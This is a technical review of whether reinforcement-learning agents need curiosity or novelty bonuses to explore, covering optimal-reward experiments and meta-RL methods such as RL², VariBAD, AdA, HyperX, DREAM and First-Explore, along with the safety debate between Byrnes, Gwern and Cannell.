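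Based on the same numbers, pretraining could make rewards frequent enough for reinforcement learning to work. A model that succeeds once in 10⁵⁰ tries will never get a reward to learn from. A model that succeeds once in a thousand tries will get rewards regularly if it makes many attempts, and training can make those successes more common. If the guess is roughly right, pretraining does for the language model what Byrnes wants curiosity to do for a beginner.

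He still held this view in July 2026, in *LLMs are (still) mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL*. *RL & search is a terrifying way to build AGI* excludes today's language models from his warning for the same reason. He accepts that this could change if reinforcement learning comes to supply much more of their ability. He also acknowledges in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that he is in a small minority, guessing that more than 95 per cent of people working on AI safety and governance think language models are on a smooth path to superintelligence. He expects it to come from a different kind of system. If the majority is right, his argument about beginners may never apply to the most capable agents.

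### Searching for the best reward

The argument for keeping a curiosity term permanently starts from the question of whether an agent's goals should be the same as its designer's. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) say in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* that researchers seldom ask this. Most work on reinforcement learning assumes the goals should be the same. Singh and colleagues instead separate the agent's goals from the designer's, using evolution as their model.

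They begin with a measure of *fitness*, a score for an agent's whole life, such as the number of meals it eats. The agent learns from a reward function r, which may be different. A search program tries many reward functions on the same kind of agent, in environments drawn from some distribution, and looks for the one with the highest average fitness:

r* = the reward function r in R that maximizes E[F(h)]

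Here R is the set of reward functions the search may try, h is the history of one agent's life under r, F(h) is the fitness of that life, and E is the average over environments and lives. One reward function in R rewards only fitness, so by definition r* does at least as well as that one, but only an experiment can show whether it does better.

*What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (2019) restates the problem using total task reward over a lifetime of many episodes as the measure of fitness. An agent can then lose reward by exploring in one episode and still end with a higher total if later episodes more than make up the loss.

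### The bird and the worms

In one experiment, Singh and colleagues put a simulated bird in a 3 × 3 grid of three dead-end corridors. A worm sits at the end of one corridor. When the bird eats it, a new worm appears at random at the end of one of the other two. The bird can see a worm only when they are on the same square, and its fitness is the number of worms it eats in 10,000 steps.

The bird learns a model of the grid by counting what has followed each of its actions, and it always takes the action that its model rates best. Its weakness is that it treats what it observes now as everything there is to know, so it can't take into account which corridors it has just searched. The search could combine two rewards:

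reward = β₁ × (1 if the bird has just eaten, otherwise 0) + β₂ × (1 − 1/c)

where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same state. The second part rewards the bird for doing what it hasn't done lately. The best weights were 0.147 for eating and 0.989 for novelty. Under them, repeating an action after ten steps earns 0.89 for novelty, about six times the reward for eating a worm.

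Sorg and colleagues ran the same task for 200,000 steps and added a bird that keeps track of where it has looked since its last meal and plans accordingly.

| Type of bird | Worms in 10,000 steps (Singh and colleagues) | Worms per 1,000 steps in the longer runs (Sorg and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for eating only | 1.1 | 0.009 |
| Random movement | 60.5 | 6.0 |
| Best mix of eating and novelty | 408.7 | 74.5 |
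| No novelty reward, but tracks where it has looked | not tested | 115.3 |

When the bird was rewarded only for eating, it usually got stuck after about one worm. Its model predicted food where the bird had found food before, but a new worm never appears where the last one was. The model also predicted that an untried action would change nothing, so the bird had no reason to try another corridor. Moving at random worked far better, and the novelty reward worked better still because it made the search systematic.

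The agent in this task must keep exploring because the right answer changes every time it eats, whereas in the two-arm problem one pull was enough to find it. For this reason, Singh and colleagues reject cancelling bonuses, which don't change the best policy and lose their influence as the agent learns. *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (2018) makes the same point more generally. If an agent lacks memory, computing power or training data, designers may want a reward that does change the best policy, because it could bring the agent's behavior closer to what they intended.

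The table's last row limits what the experiment can prove. The novelty reward depends on the bird's history, which the bird's own model ignores, so the reward gave the bird a memory it otherwise lacked. With a proper memory and no novelty reward, the bird ate about 55 per cent more worms. This fits Gwern's condition that an agent needs memory before curiosity can emerge. The researchers also chose the novelty measure by hand, with this task in mind, and used the search only to find the two weights.

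Sorg and colleagues found the same pattern when they let the bird see the worm but limited how far ahead it could plan. At intermediate depths the novelty reward helped a lot, sometimes as much as two extra steps of planning. Once the bird could plan eight steps ahead, enough to reach a worm from anywhere in the grid, no added reward could improve on the reward for eating. They conjecture that a separate internal reward helps less as an agent becomes less limited, but they still recommend such rewards for practical agents, which always have some limits.

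The theory is therefore compatible with the argument that reward alone is enough. An ideal agent needs no curiosity term, but a limited one may need it while it has a limitation that seeking novelty can offset. More capability reduces the need only if it removes that limitation. For example, a larger network that still forgot where it had looked would have the same problem as the bird.

### Curiosity and empowerment as near necessities

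Jacob Cannell, who debated these questions with Byrnes online, makes the broader claim that drives for curiosity and empowerment are nearly unavoidable in any general agent. He uses "empowerment" to mean the mutual information between an agent's actions and the future state of the world. This is zero if the agent's actions make no difference and high if they largely determine what happens next.

Cannell argues that agents need drives such as curiosity because the real world, unlike an Atari game, provides no score. Hunger and thirst can't train a brain, he says, because they are soon satisfied, whereas a brain can always learn from the wish to influence the world. A baby that has heard people talk can learn to speak by finding out which movements of its larynx produce which sounds, with no separate reward for talking. He adds that whether designers write the reward by hand matters little,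 since success will require these drives either way.

Cannell also argues that knowledge and influence are useful for almost any long-term goal. But this is a reason to think that a capable agent would seek them without a special reward. The argument supports a built-in drive only for agents that can't yet work out the connection, which brings Cannell close to Byrnes's view. He recommends the drives as a way to bootstrap an agent and considers them completely unsafe without others, such as altruism.

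Byrnes and Cannell disagree about which drive agents need. Byrnes sees no need to reward empowerment, because a curious agent can learn that influence helps it find things out. Cannell replies that empowerment seems immune to traps such as Rule 110. But the random display that Viteri and colleagues analysed also traps a perfect maximizer of empowerment. Cannell was unsure which measure is best, and noted that in some data from Atari and Minecraft, information gain fitted human behaviour better than empowerment did.

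### The facts in dispute

All these writers accept that information can be worth seeking as a means to another goal, but they disagree on four questions that evidence could settle.

- Does training on task reward alone produce agents that explore well? Gwern expects it to, if the simulations are varied enough. Byrnes expects agents that start from nothing to fail without a curiosity term.
- What does the exploring during that training? An agent might learn to explore from task reward only because random actions, an entropy term or a supply of easy tasks brought it the first rewards. Designers would then have dropped the bonus and still have provided the exploration by hand.
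- Does pretraining remove the cold start? A model trained on human text begins with a great deal of knowledge about what is worth finding out. It might still explore badly in an environment that nobody has written about.
- Does the risk go away with the term? An agent with no curiosity term would still look for information that served its goals, and one that had the term early in training might keep a taste for novelty after developers switched it off.

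## Whether agents trained on many tasks learn to explore from reward alone

Since 2016, researchers have been able to use *meta-reinforcement learning* to test whether agents learn to explore well from task reward alone. This method trains one agent on many tasks so that it learns to adapt to a new task from its experience in that task. Some of these agents learned to give up reward for information, although their designers rewarded them only for the task. It is less clear how much of their exploration came from the reward rather than from other parts of the training.

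### How the training works

Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, and Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, independently arrived at nearly the same method. Both groups used a neural network with a memory and trained it in a loop:

1. Draw a task at random from a large collection, such as a maze with a new layout and a target in a new place.
2. Clear the agent's memory and let it act in that task for several episodes. At each step the network receives the new state, its own last action and the reward that followed. The memory carries over from one episode to the next.
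3. Add up the task reward from all the episodes.
4. Adjust the network's weights so that actions followed by more reward than expected become more likely.
5. Draw another task and repeat.

The episodes spent in one task form a *task block*. After training, the designers freeze the weights, so any improvement during a new block must come from the agent's memory. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* describes this as slow learning in the weights and fast learning in the memory.

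Training looks for the weights θ that maximize

J(θ) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … + γᴴ⁻¹r_H]

where r₁ is the task reward at the first step, H is the number of steps in the whole block, and E is the average over tasks and runs. This is the Bayes-adaptive problem described earlier, with the collection of training tasks as the prior. The sum doesn't stop at the end of an episode, so something the agent learns in its first episode can add to the total through the reward it collects in later ones.

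In one of Wang and colleagues' experiments, for example, the agent has five pulls on a bandit with eleven arms. Nine arms give a reward of 1 and one gives 5, and the position of the best arm changes from block to block. The eleventh arm gives between 0.1 and 1, and the amount reveals where the best arm is. A reward of 0.2 means the best arm is number two.

On the first pull, the informative arm gives an average reward of 0.55, and any other arm gives 1.4. If training counted only the next reward, the agent would learn to avoid the informative arm. But training also counted the rewards that followed the first pull. An agent that pulls the informative arm once and then uses the clue earns 0.55 + 4 × 5 = 20.55 on average, while one that searches the ordinary arms one by one earns 11. The trained agent learned to pull the informative arm once and then stay with the best one.

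This is directed exploration, and the reward contained no bonus for it. Thompson sampling doesn't produce this strategy even with the correct prior, because it pulls only arms that might be the best, and the informative arm is never the best.

Training credits the first pull only if the agent can already use the clue. *Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation for Meta-Reinforcement Learning without Sacrifices* (2020) accepts that this kind of training can produce optimal exploration but describes the optimization as challenging. Wang and colleagues also had some help from an entropy term, which they gradually reduced to zero during training.

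### How good the learned strategies were

Duan and colleagues compared their agent, also called RL², with hand-designed bandit algorithms. Each arm gave a reward of 1 or 0, with a fixed probability of a 1 drawn uniformly from between 0 and 1. One of these algorithms, the Gittins index, is Bayes-optimal when the pulls go on forever and later rewards are discounted. Another, the greedy rule, always pulls the arm with the highest estimated average reward.

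| Arms | Pulls | Random | Greedy | Thompson sampling | Gittins index | RL² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 5.0 | 6.6 | 5.7 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 5 | 100 | 49.9 | 74.8 | 74.7 | 78.3 | 78.7 |
| 50 | 500 | 249.6 | 402.8 | 427.2 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

RL² matched the best rules on the small problems but did worse than them on the largest one. To find out why, Duan and colleagues trained the same network to copy the Gittins rule, and it then did as well as the rule. The network could therefore represent a better strategy than the one it had learned through reinforcement learning.

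They also compared RL² with several other algorithms, including one that added a bonus for rarely tried states and actions, on randomly generated environments with ten states and five actions. With 10 episodes per environment, RL² scored 156 points and the bonus algorithm 150. With 100 episodes, RL² scored 1,914 and the bonus algorithm 1,935. Duan and colleagues think RL² did better with fewer episodes because it started exploiting sooner, when there wasn't enough time to learn the whole environment anyway. Rewards were plentiful in these environments, so the comparison provides little evidence about tasks like Montezuma's Revenge.

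In a 3D maze, RL² took 52 steps on average to reach the target in its first episode and 39 in its second, when it could use information from the first. Sometimes it failed to retain the target's location and searched again. These figures come from the best training run, and results varied greatly between runs.

The learned strategy also depends on the training tasks. Wang and colleagues trained some agents on pairs of arms whose reward probabilities always added up to 1, so pulling either arm gave information about both. These agents did well on similar pairs, but worse than other agents when the two arms were unrelated, because they had learned a prior that was wrong for the new problem.

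In *VariBAD*, Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues (2019) made the agent's beliefs explicit. One network summarizes the agent's history as a probability distribution over possible tasks. Another predicts past and future states and rewards from that summary, and its errors train both networks. The policy takes the current state and the summary as input. The prediction errors add a training signal besides the task reward, but they aren't an exploration bonus, because the policy isn't rewarded for good or bad predictions.

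In one test, the agent had to find a hidden goal on a 5 × 5 grid, with a reward of +1 for each step on the goal and −0.1 for each step elsewhere. The agent learned to sweep the cells that could still contain the goal, and from the third episode it did as well as an agent that knew the location from the start. A Bayes-optimal agent reaches that level by the second episode. Posterior sampling, the method Gwern suggests for large populations of agents, needed six episodes. It walks to one guessed location after another and often crosses cells it has already checked.

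### AdA and a much larger set of tasks

These experiments used small families of similar tasks. DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team tried the method at a far larger scale in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023). Its agent, AdA, acts in a simulated 3D world with more than 10⁴⁰ possible tasks. Many have hidden rules about what happens when objects meet. For example, bringing a yellow sphere near a black cube might make the sphere disappear and a purple cube appear. AdA earns reward only while its goal is satisfied, with none for partial progress.

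AdA trained for 100 billion steps, with one to six attempts at each task. It then improved with further attempts on more than 80 per cent of 1,000 new tasks from the same generator. On a hand-made task in which the wrong pair of objects disappears when combined, it tried different combinations, found one that worked, and then repeated it more efficiently. On 30 hand-made tasks, its scores rose about as fast as human players' scores, although the humans complained of lag, which may have lowered their scores.

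This is the strongest evidence for Gwern's prediction, but besides varied tasks and a reward, the team needed an automatic curriculum that chose tasks near the limit of AdA's ability. When the team drew training tasks uniformly at random, AdA did much worse, because most were too hard or too easy to learn from. One option the team considered was to choose tasks based on the error in AdA's predictions of its world. Pathak and colleagues had used a similar error as a curiosity bonus, but here it would select tasks without changing the reward for actions.

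Adaptation also depended on the agent's memory. A standard recurrent network failed to adapt, and adding attention, which lets a network look up particular moments in its past, fixed most of the problem. AdA began its training by partly copying a smaller agent trained from scratch in the same way.

AdA still failed on some tasks that humans could solve. One required using an object as a tool to move another, which is extremely rare in its training world. So even training from a pool of 25 billion tasks, as in this experiment, didn't teach it to try everything a person would.

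### Testing the conditions one at a time

AdA combined so many ingredients that it's hard to tell which ones are necessary for exploration. In August 2025, Micah Rentschler and Jesse Roberts tried to isolate the necessary ones in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*. They proposed the three conditions mentioned earlier (a recurring environment, memory, and credit over a long enough time) and removed them one by one.

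The agent was Llama 3.2, a pretrained language model with 3 billion parameters. It was then trained by Q-learning, in which a network estimates the future reward for each action and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. The model's input was a record of recent actions, observations and rewards, so the input's length determined how far back the agent could remember.

One task was a three-armed bandit with one pull per episode. The other was Frozen Lake, a grid where the agent must reach a goal without falling into a hole. Reaching the goal after t steps earned a reward of 1/t. After each episode the task changed with probability 1/n, so each block on the same task lasted n episodes on average. A separate discount factor controlled how much reward from later episodes counted. In the table, 0 is the average score of random play and 1 is the score of an agent that already knows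 the best actions.

| Condition | Three-arm bandit | Frozen Lake |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks of 30 episodes on average, memory of 1,024 tokens, credit across episodes | 0.704 | 0.670 |
| Blocks of 3 episodes on average | 0.325 | 0.254 |
| Blocks of 1 episode | 0.043 | −0.050 |
| Memory of 256 tokens | 0.792 | 0.120 |
| Memory of 64 tokens | 0.547 | −0.001 |
| Memory of 32 tokens | −0.052 | not reported |
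| No credit across episodes | little change | 0.408 |

With long blocks, the agent beat Thompson sampling, which scored 0.614 on the bandit. Rentschler and Roberts conclude that exploration can emerge from reward alone, but only if the agent has memory and the task repeats.

The scores are only indirect evidence for this, because they measure reward, not exploration. When a bandit block lasts only one pull, the agent can't learn anything in time to use it, so no strategy can beat random play on average. Thompson sampling scored −0.066 in that condition. The result confirms that information was worthless there, but it doesn't show whether the agent had stopped looking for it. Similarly, an agent with almost no memory would score badly even if it explored constantly, because it would forget what it found.

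During the first three episodes in one Frozen Lake grid, the agent spent about 9 per cent of its steps in holes and never reached the goal. From the eighth episode on, it almost never fell in and sometimes reached the goal. But in some other runs, it never found the goal or wasted its time walking into walls.

Nishimori, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of Exploration in Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning via Retrying*, arrive at the condition about repetition by a different argument. They argue that exploring is pointless for an agent that gets only one try, and their objective scores a policy on the best of M attempts. Suppose one of two arms gives a reward of 1 and the other 0, and there is a 75 per cent chance that the right-hand arm is the good one. With M = 1, the agent should always choose the right-hand arm, for an expected reward of 0.75. With M = 2, the agent should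 choose that arm only 75 per cent of the time, which raises the expected best reward to about 0.81.

On a set of simplified Atari games, the agent did better than a standard one with an entropy term. It explores without a bonus, but its designers still chose how much it explores by setting M. The method also makes the agent's choices more varied without teaching it to plan a search.

### Why exploration on the bandit survived

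Rentschler and Roberts's agent did about as well on the bandit when it got no credit for reward in later episodes (last row of the table). Without that credit, it was trained to maximize only the reward from its next pull. They had expected exploration to disappear under this condition.

One proposed explanation, called "pseudo-Thompson sampling", is that the agent was doing something close to Thompson sampling. In Thompson sampling, an agent draws a random value for each arm from the rewards it considers plausible, then picks the arm with the highest draw. A network that predicts the next reward normally gives its best estimate of the average instead. But small, irrelevant details in a long input may push a transformer's estimates up or down in a way that resembles a random draw.

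As evidence, Rentschler and Roberts ran the agent many times on the same bandit, each time with a different random history in its input. Its choices varied widely between runs at first and became more consistent as it gained experience. They acknowledge that they have no theory establishing the mechanism.

A simpler explanation fits the same evidence. A greedy agent can sample several arms without placing any value on information. Suppose, as in Duan and colleagues' bandits, that an arm's chance of giving a reward is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. That chance is then 1/2 on average for an untried arm, 1/3 for an arm that failed on its only try, and 2/3 for one that succeeded. A greedy agent that knows this will leave an arm after one failure and try a new one, because the new arm is more likely to give a reward.

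Training a network to predict the next reward should produce roughly these averages, which are enough to do well in short blocks. In Duan and colleagues' results, the greedy rule beat Thompson sampling by 6.6 to 5.7 over 10 pulls and matched it over 100. Rentschler and Roberts, whose blocks averaged 30 pulls, compared their agent with Thompson sampling and an epsilon-greedy rule, but not with a purely greedy one. The agent's varied first choices are also consistent with a greedy rule, since untried arms have equal estimated rewards and any small disturbance can decide between them.

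If this explanation is right, the three-arm bandit is too easy to show whether an agent seeks information. The bandit with the informative arm is a better test, because neither a greedy agent nor Thompson sampling would ever pull that arm. Wang and colleagues' agent did pull it, so it must have learned to do so from the reward that came later.

Credit across episodes did matter in Frozen Lake, which is also a better test. Without that credit, the score fell from 0.670 to 0.408. The agent could still do fairly well because looking for the goal helps it earn reward within the same episode, and finding the goal also happens to help in later episodes.

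### Where the random actions came in

The agent also relied on more than reward, because Rentschler and Roberts generated all the training data in advance by choosing actions uniformly at random. The model learned from these records which actions led to reward, so it never had to explore for itself during training. This works for a three-armed bandit or a small grid, where random actions soon reach everything that matters. In the 20-choice task described earlier, the records would contain almost nothing to learn from.

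Rentschler and Roberts also used random play in the tests, filling the model's input with a history of random actions before each one. If that history came from the task being tested, the agent started with information about the task that it hadn't gathered itself. But the agent's choices settled down only as its own experience grew, which suggests that the history did not come from that task. A network with fixed weights gives the same answer to the same input, so the different histories could have produced much of the variety in the agent's first choices. Rentschler and Roberts themselves attribute the agent's exploration to that variety.

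Their experiment therefore shows that a model can learn a useful strategy for new tasks from task reward and random data. Byrnes doubts that a beginner could have collected the data without help, and the experiment doesn't show otherwise.

### Larger tests in 2026

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) removed the random data in *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*. They trained Qwen3, an open language model, on five games, including Minesweeper, Wordle and Blackjack. The model played each game three times in a row with its earlier attempts still in its input, and it chose its own actions throughout. Its reward was the number of successful attempts, with nothing for partial progress or for gathering information.

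The training method compares several complete runs of the same game. Every action in a run gets credit for that run's total successes, minus the group average. A probing move in the first attempt therefore gets credit if it leads to two later wins. Useless moves in the same run get the same credit, and training has to average this out over many runs.

Lin and colleagues then tested the model on two games it hadn't trained on, a maze and the code-breaking game Mastermind. The 14-billion-parameter version matched GPT-5.2, a much stronger model from OpenAI, and did far better than a model given ordinary reinforcement learning. Larger versions of Qwen3 also gained more than smaller ones. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) also rewards success across several attempts.

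This is better evidence than the Llama experiment, because the model explored for itself and the test games were new. But the model had already learned a great deal from text, so it wasn't a beginner in Byrnes's sense. Each block was also limited to three attempts, because the model's input could hold only about 32,000 tokens.

Memory is also a practical limit for other designs. *METTA* (2026) notes that an agent's history grows with both the length and the number of its episodes, and that attending to all of it takes more and more computation. Its agent keeps detailed memories of each episode along with summaries across episodes. In a maze with rare rewards, the agent explored new areas in later episodes and repeated fewer of its old paths.

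Designers also have to supply enough different tasks. In *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) trained agents on a grid of 81 cells, varying the layouts and rewards. The agents did nearly as well on unseen tasks as on familiar ones only when they had trained on many layouts and many reward functions. Simulators are making new environments easier to create, but good reward functions remain hard to write in large numbers. Grigsby and colleagues call projects on AdA's scale "rare exceptions". Their own method trains the agent partly without task rewards and adds back a novelty bonus to make it explore.

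## Who explores while the exploration strategy is being learned

Training on many tasks can teach an agent that exploring leads to reward, but only after some of its exploring has done so. At first the agent explores badly, rarely finds anything useful, and doesn't know how to use what it finds. If the training tasks seldom give a reward, the agent has to find a good way of searching by chance, much as earlier agents had to find the first key in Montezuma's Revenge.

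*Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation for Meta-Reinforcement Learning without Sacrifices* calls this a chicken-and-egg problem and gives the example of a robot chef. The robot gets no reward for finding ingredients until it can cook, and it can't learn to cook until it finds them.

### How training can teach an agent not to explore

The problem is worse when exploring reduces immediate reward. Suppose an agent has four episodes with the same closed box. There is a 30 per cent chance that the box holds a treasure, worth +1 every time the agent opens it, and a 70 per cent chance that it holds a trap, worth −1. Leaving the box shut earns 0. Opening it in the first episode loses 0.4 on average. But an agent that opens the box again only if it found treasure gains 0.9 on average over the other three episodes, for a total of 0.5.

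Let p be the probability that the agent opens the box in the first episode, and q the probability that it returns to a known treasure in each later one. If it never returns to a trap and never opens an unknown box later, its expected total is

J = p × (0.9q − 0.4)

Raising p increases J only if q is above about 0.44. Raising q always helps, but only at a rate of 0.9p, which is tiny if the agent rarely opens the box. Suppose both start at 0.1, because an untrained agent rarely finds its way to the same place twice. Training that follows the slope of J at first lowers p at a rate of 0.31 and raises q at a rate of 0.09. When p reaches zero, q is still below 0.12. The agent then never opens the box, so it can't learn to use what is inside, and further training changes nothing. If both had started at 0.5, the agent would have learned to explore.

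The rewards in this example come from a maze that Norman and Clune (2023) used to test real agents in *First-Explore, then Exploit*. They found the same failure in a bandit with ten arms, where one arm always gives a reward of 0.5 and the others give 0 on average, though the best of them usually gives much more. In four of five training runs, RL² learned to pull only the safe arm, scoring exactly 50 points in 100 pulls. When Norman and Clune cut the safe arm's reward to 0, which meant that trying other arms no longer required giving up any reward, RL² averaged 117.9 points.

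### HyperX: bonuses that fade during training

One remedy is to add a bonus while the agent is learning how to explore and remove it before training ends. In the box example, a bonus of 0.5 for opening an unfamiliar box makes it worthwhile to raise p whatever q is. The agent then opens the box often enough to learn to use it. Once q is above 0.44, designers can remove the bonus and the agent will keep exploring.

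*Exploration in Approximate Hyper-State Space for Meta Reinforcement Learning* applies this idea in HyperX, which adds two bonuses to VariBAD. The first is RND's novelty bonus, computed from both the agent's state and its beliefs. A familiar place counts as new if the agent arrives there with a different belief, so the bonus encourages different ways of searching. The beliefs are meaningless early in training, so the second bonus rewards the agent for going where its belief network makes poor predictions, which collects the data the network needs. The weights on both bonuses shrink to zero during training so that the finished agent maximizes only task reward.

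In one test, a simulated running robot had to find out whether it was meant to run forward or backward. It got no useful reward until it was more than five units from the start, so it had to run that far in one direction and turn around if it had guessed wrong. HyperX averaged 819.6 points, while six earlier methods scored between −1.1 and −0.1.

The researchers then gave an agent the correct beliefs at every step, so it did not have to learn inference. It scored −3.0 without a bonus and 824 with the novelty bonus, which is the strongest result here in favour of a bonus. Correct beliefs are half of what an agent needs under the Bayes-adaptive theory, but they were useless to this agent without the bonus because it had never walked far enough to earn any reward.

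In another test of HyperX, a treasure lay somewhere on a circle around a mountain, and the agent could see it only from the top. Climbing was penalised slightly more than walking round the circle, but it was the faster way to find the treasure. HyperX learned to climb despite the penalty in all ten runs, while RL² and VariBAD always learned to walk round.

Other tasks did not need the bonuses. On a benchmark of robot-arm tasks that give a reward only for success, VariBAD without a bonus learned to reach and to push objects with a 100 per cent success rate. On the harder task of picking up and placing an object, VariBAD and HyperX each learned something in only one of 20 runs.

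### MetaCURE and DREAM: rewards for information

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *MetaCURE*, divide the work between two policies. An explorer acts in the first episodes of a new task, and an exploiter uses what the explorer found. The exploiter learns from task reward alone. The explorer also gets a reward for information about which task it is in:

information reward = error of a predictor that sees only the agent's history − error of a predictor that also knows the task

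The reward is high where knowing the task would make the next observation easier to predict. Early in training it works much like ordinary curiosity, because the predictor that knows the task learns about three times as fast as the one that doesn't, and its error soon becomes small. Later the reward is high mainly in places where a goal might be. It also avoids the noisy television problem. In a region of random readings, the error of the predictor that knows the task averaged 1.312, but the reward averaged −0.006 because both predictors did equally badly.

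When Zhang and colleagues removed the information reward, they saw a "massive decrease in performance". By their formula, this leaves the explorer with only the task reward, so the test shows that task reward was a poor guide for this explorer. But they measured the exploiter's final score, not exploration directly, and they didn't try another way of training the explorer. The information reward isn't sufficient alone, either. VariBAD did no better with it, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to VariBAD's using one policy for both exploring and exploiting. On the forward-or-backward task, VariBAD scored −0.3 with the information reward and 811 with both that reward and HyperX's novelty bonus.

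DREAM, the method introduced with the robot-chef example, gives every training task a label. The exploiter reads a compressed version of the label, so it can learn to cook in kitchen 12 before the explorer has explored it. The compression discards whatever the exploiter doesn't need, such as the colour of the walls. The explorer then earns a reward for each observation that makes the compressed label easier to work out, minus a small penalty per step. In a new kitchen, which has no useful label, the exploiter uses the explorer's findings instead.

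DREAM avoids this circular dependence because each policy can learn before the other is any good. In a 3D world where a sign behind a barrier showed which object to collect, only DREAM learned to walk round and read the sign. The other trained methods avoided all the objects because collecting a wrong one lost them a point. Across its tests, DREAM earned 90 per cent more reward than the best earlier methods.

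DREAM is sometimes cited as an example of exploration without curiosity, but its explorer has a designer-written reward for information. Unlike in MetaCURE, the task reward determines which information counts. In a test with useful and useless buses, DREAM ignored the useless ones, while a version without the compression wasted exploration on them. Norman and Clune object that a label carries no information about a task the agent hasn't met, so DREAM may not work when every training task is new.

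### Explorers that learn from later task reward

Designers can also leave out the bonus and change which rewards count. *Some Considerations on Learning to Explore via Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Stadie, Yang and colleagues, 2018) does this with E-RL², a small change to RL². The agent still sees its rewards in the exploration episodes, but training counts only the rewards from later episodes. In the box example, J becomes 0.9pq, so raising p increases J whenever q is above zero. With both at 0.1, the slope with respect to p is only 0.09, but it is now positive, so training favours exploring.

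Stadie and colleagues tested the method on grids whose colours and rules changed from task to task. RL² usually found one goal and stopped exploring, while E-RL² reached the best final score. They say it differs from curiosity methods because it only makes better use of the existing reward. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reflection for Agentic Search* (2026) offers the same change as an option for language models that search for information.

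E-RL² removes the penalty for exploring, but rewards are still scarce. *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* points out that ignoring some rewards makes the remaining ones sparser. In DREAM's tests, E-RL² did no better on the bus tasks than an agent that didn't explore at all.

First-Explore, Norman and Clune's own method, separates the explorer from the exploiter as MetaCURE does, but without an information reward:

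1. The explorer plays an episode in a new task.
2. The exploiter plays one episode, with the record of everything the explorer has done there.
3. If the exploiter beats its best score so far in that task, training makes the explorer's actions more likely. If it matches or beats that score, training makes its own actions more likely.
4. After many tasks, the designers test how many exploration episodes give the highest total reward, and fix that number.

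In *Learning to Explore with Meta-Policy Gradient*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2018) had used a similar idea on single tasks. They rewarded an explorer policy for how much a second policy improved after training on the explorer's data. The explorer tended to visit new states even though it wasn't rewarded for novelty.

Norman and Clune tested First-Explore on the bandit, on dark rooms with hidden treasures and traps, and on the maze. In all three, exploring at first means giving up reward.

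| Method | Bandit | Treasure rooms | Maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-Explore | 127.7 | 2.0 | 0.47 |
| RL² | 56.1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| VariBAD | not reported | 0.2 | 0 |
| HyperX | not reported | −0.2 | 0.07 |
| Random actions | 5.2 | −5.5 | −0.23 |

In the maze, where the highest possible average is about 0.64, RL² and VariBAD learned to spin on the spot. In the treasure rooms, HyperX explored a little before its bonus faded, but it never learned to use what it found, and afterwards it mostly stayed still. Training for ten times as long didn't help. The box example predicts this result if the bonus ends while q is still too low, although HyperX's success on the mountain shows that it can overcome some penalties. Norman and Clune chose these tasks to expose the failure, so the size of First-Explore's lead is little evidence of how it would compare on ordinary tasks.

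First-Explore has its own safety problem because its explorer doesn't try to avoid penalties; only the exploiter's later score matters. Norman and Clune warn that a cooking robot trying a new recipe might endanger people or damage the kitchen despite a negative reward. An agent can therefore take dangerous risks to learn something even if its designers never rewarded novelty. Norman and Clune suggest adding a safety penalty to the explorer's training.

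### Easier tasks, better rewards and existing data

A curriculum like AdA's can also get exploration started. If 70 per cent of the boxes held treasure, opening one would earn 0.4 on average in the first episode, so the agent would learn to open boxes and return to the good ones. Designers could then switch to boxes that are mostly traps, and exploring would still increase the agent's expected reward as long as q had passed 0.44.

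Norman and Clune propose a curriculum for problems too hard to solve by luck, in which the agent begins with random exploration, learns to use what it finds, then learns to explore a little better, and so on. Their results partly support this, since RL² and VariBAD did reasonably well in treasure rooms without traps (7.2 and 9.6 points, against 11.1 for First-Explore). But Norman and Clune didn't report whether an agent trained on those rooms would keep exploring in rooms with traps. AdA shows that a curriculum can work on a very large scale, though they suspect that its tasks rarely required giving up reward in an early episode.

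A more informative task reward can do the same job as an exploration bonus. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* used a grid with an invisible path that the agent had to find and remember. With a reward only at the end, one type of network succeeded 16 per cent of the time without a bonus and 56 per cent with one. When the designers also rewarded each step of progress along the path, it succeeded 75 per cent of the time without a bonus, and adding the same bonus lowered this to 61 per cent. But the designers had to know where the path was to write that reward. The bonus also didn't help an agent without memory, whose success rate fell from 6 per cent to zero when the bonus was added.

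Finally, someone else may already have done the exploring. Expert demonstrations can show an agent its first successes, and the random records that Rentschler and Roberts's agent learned from did so for small tasks. Grigsby and colleagues note that learning to adapt is harder from a fixed dataset, because the agent's own choices will later lead it into situations the data doesn't cover.

### A temporary bonus and no bonus at all

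These methods differ in whether a bonus ever shaped the finished agent, and whether it was still there when training ended.

| Method | Reward for novelty or information | Present at the end of training? | Other help |
|---|---|---|---|
| HyperX | Novelty and prediction error | No | A schedule for removing the bonuses |
| MetaCURE | Information about the task | Yes, for the explorer | Task labels |
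| DREAM | Information the exploiter needs | Yes, for the explorer | Task labels |
| E-RL² | None | No | Exploration episodes that don't count |
| First-Explore | None | No | A separate explorer |
| Curriculum | None | No | Easier tasks |

A finished HyperX agent and a finished First-Explore agent both work without a bonus, but they were trained differently. HyperX's network learned to seek novelty for part of its training, and later training pushes against that habit only where it lowers reward. Halfway through training on the mountain task, the agent stayed at the top to collect its bonus. By the end of training, it climbed, saw the treasure and left, because staying there reduced its reward. In the treasure rooms, the trained HyperX agent moved around much more than RL² or VariBAD, mostly over squares it had already visited, where moving carried no penalty. This may be a leftover from the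 bonus, but nobody tested that explanation.

An agent trained without a bonus may still become curious. Norman and Clune think that First-Explore, with a good enough curriculum, could develop "intrinsic motivations such as an analogue of curiosity".

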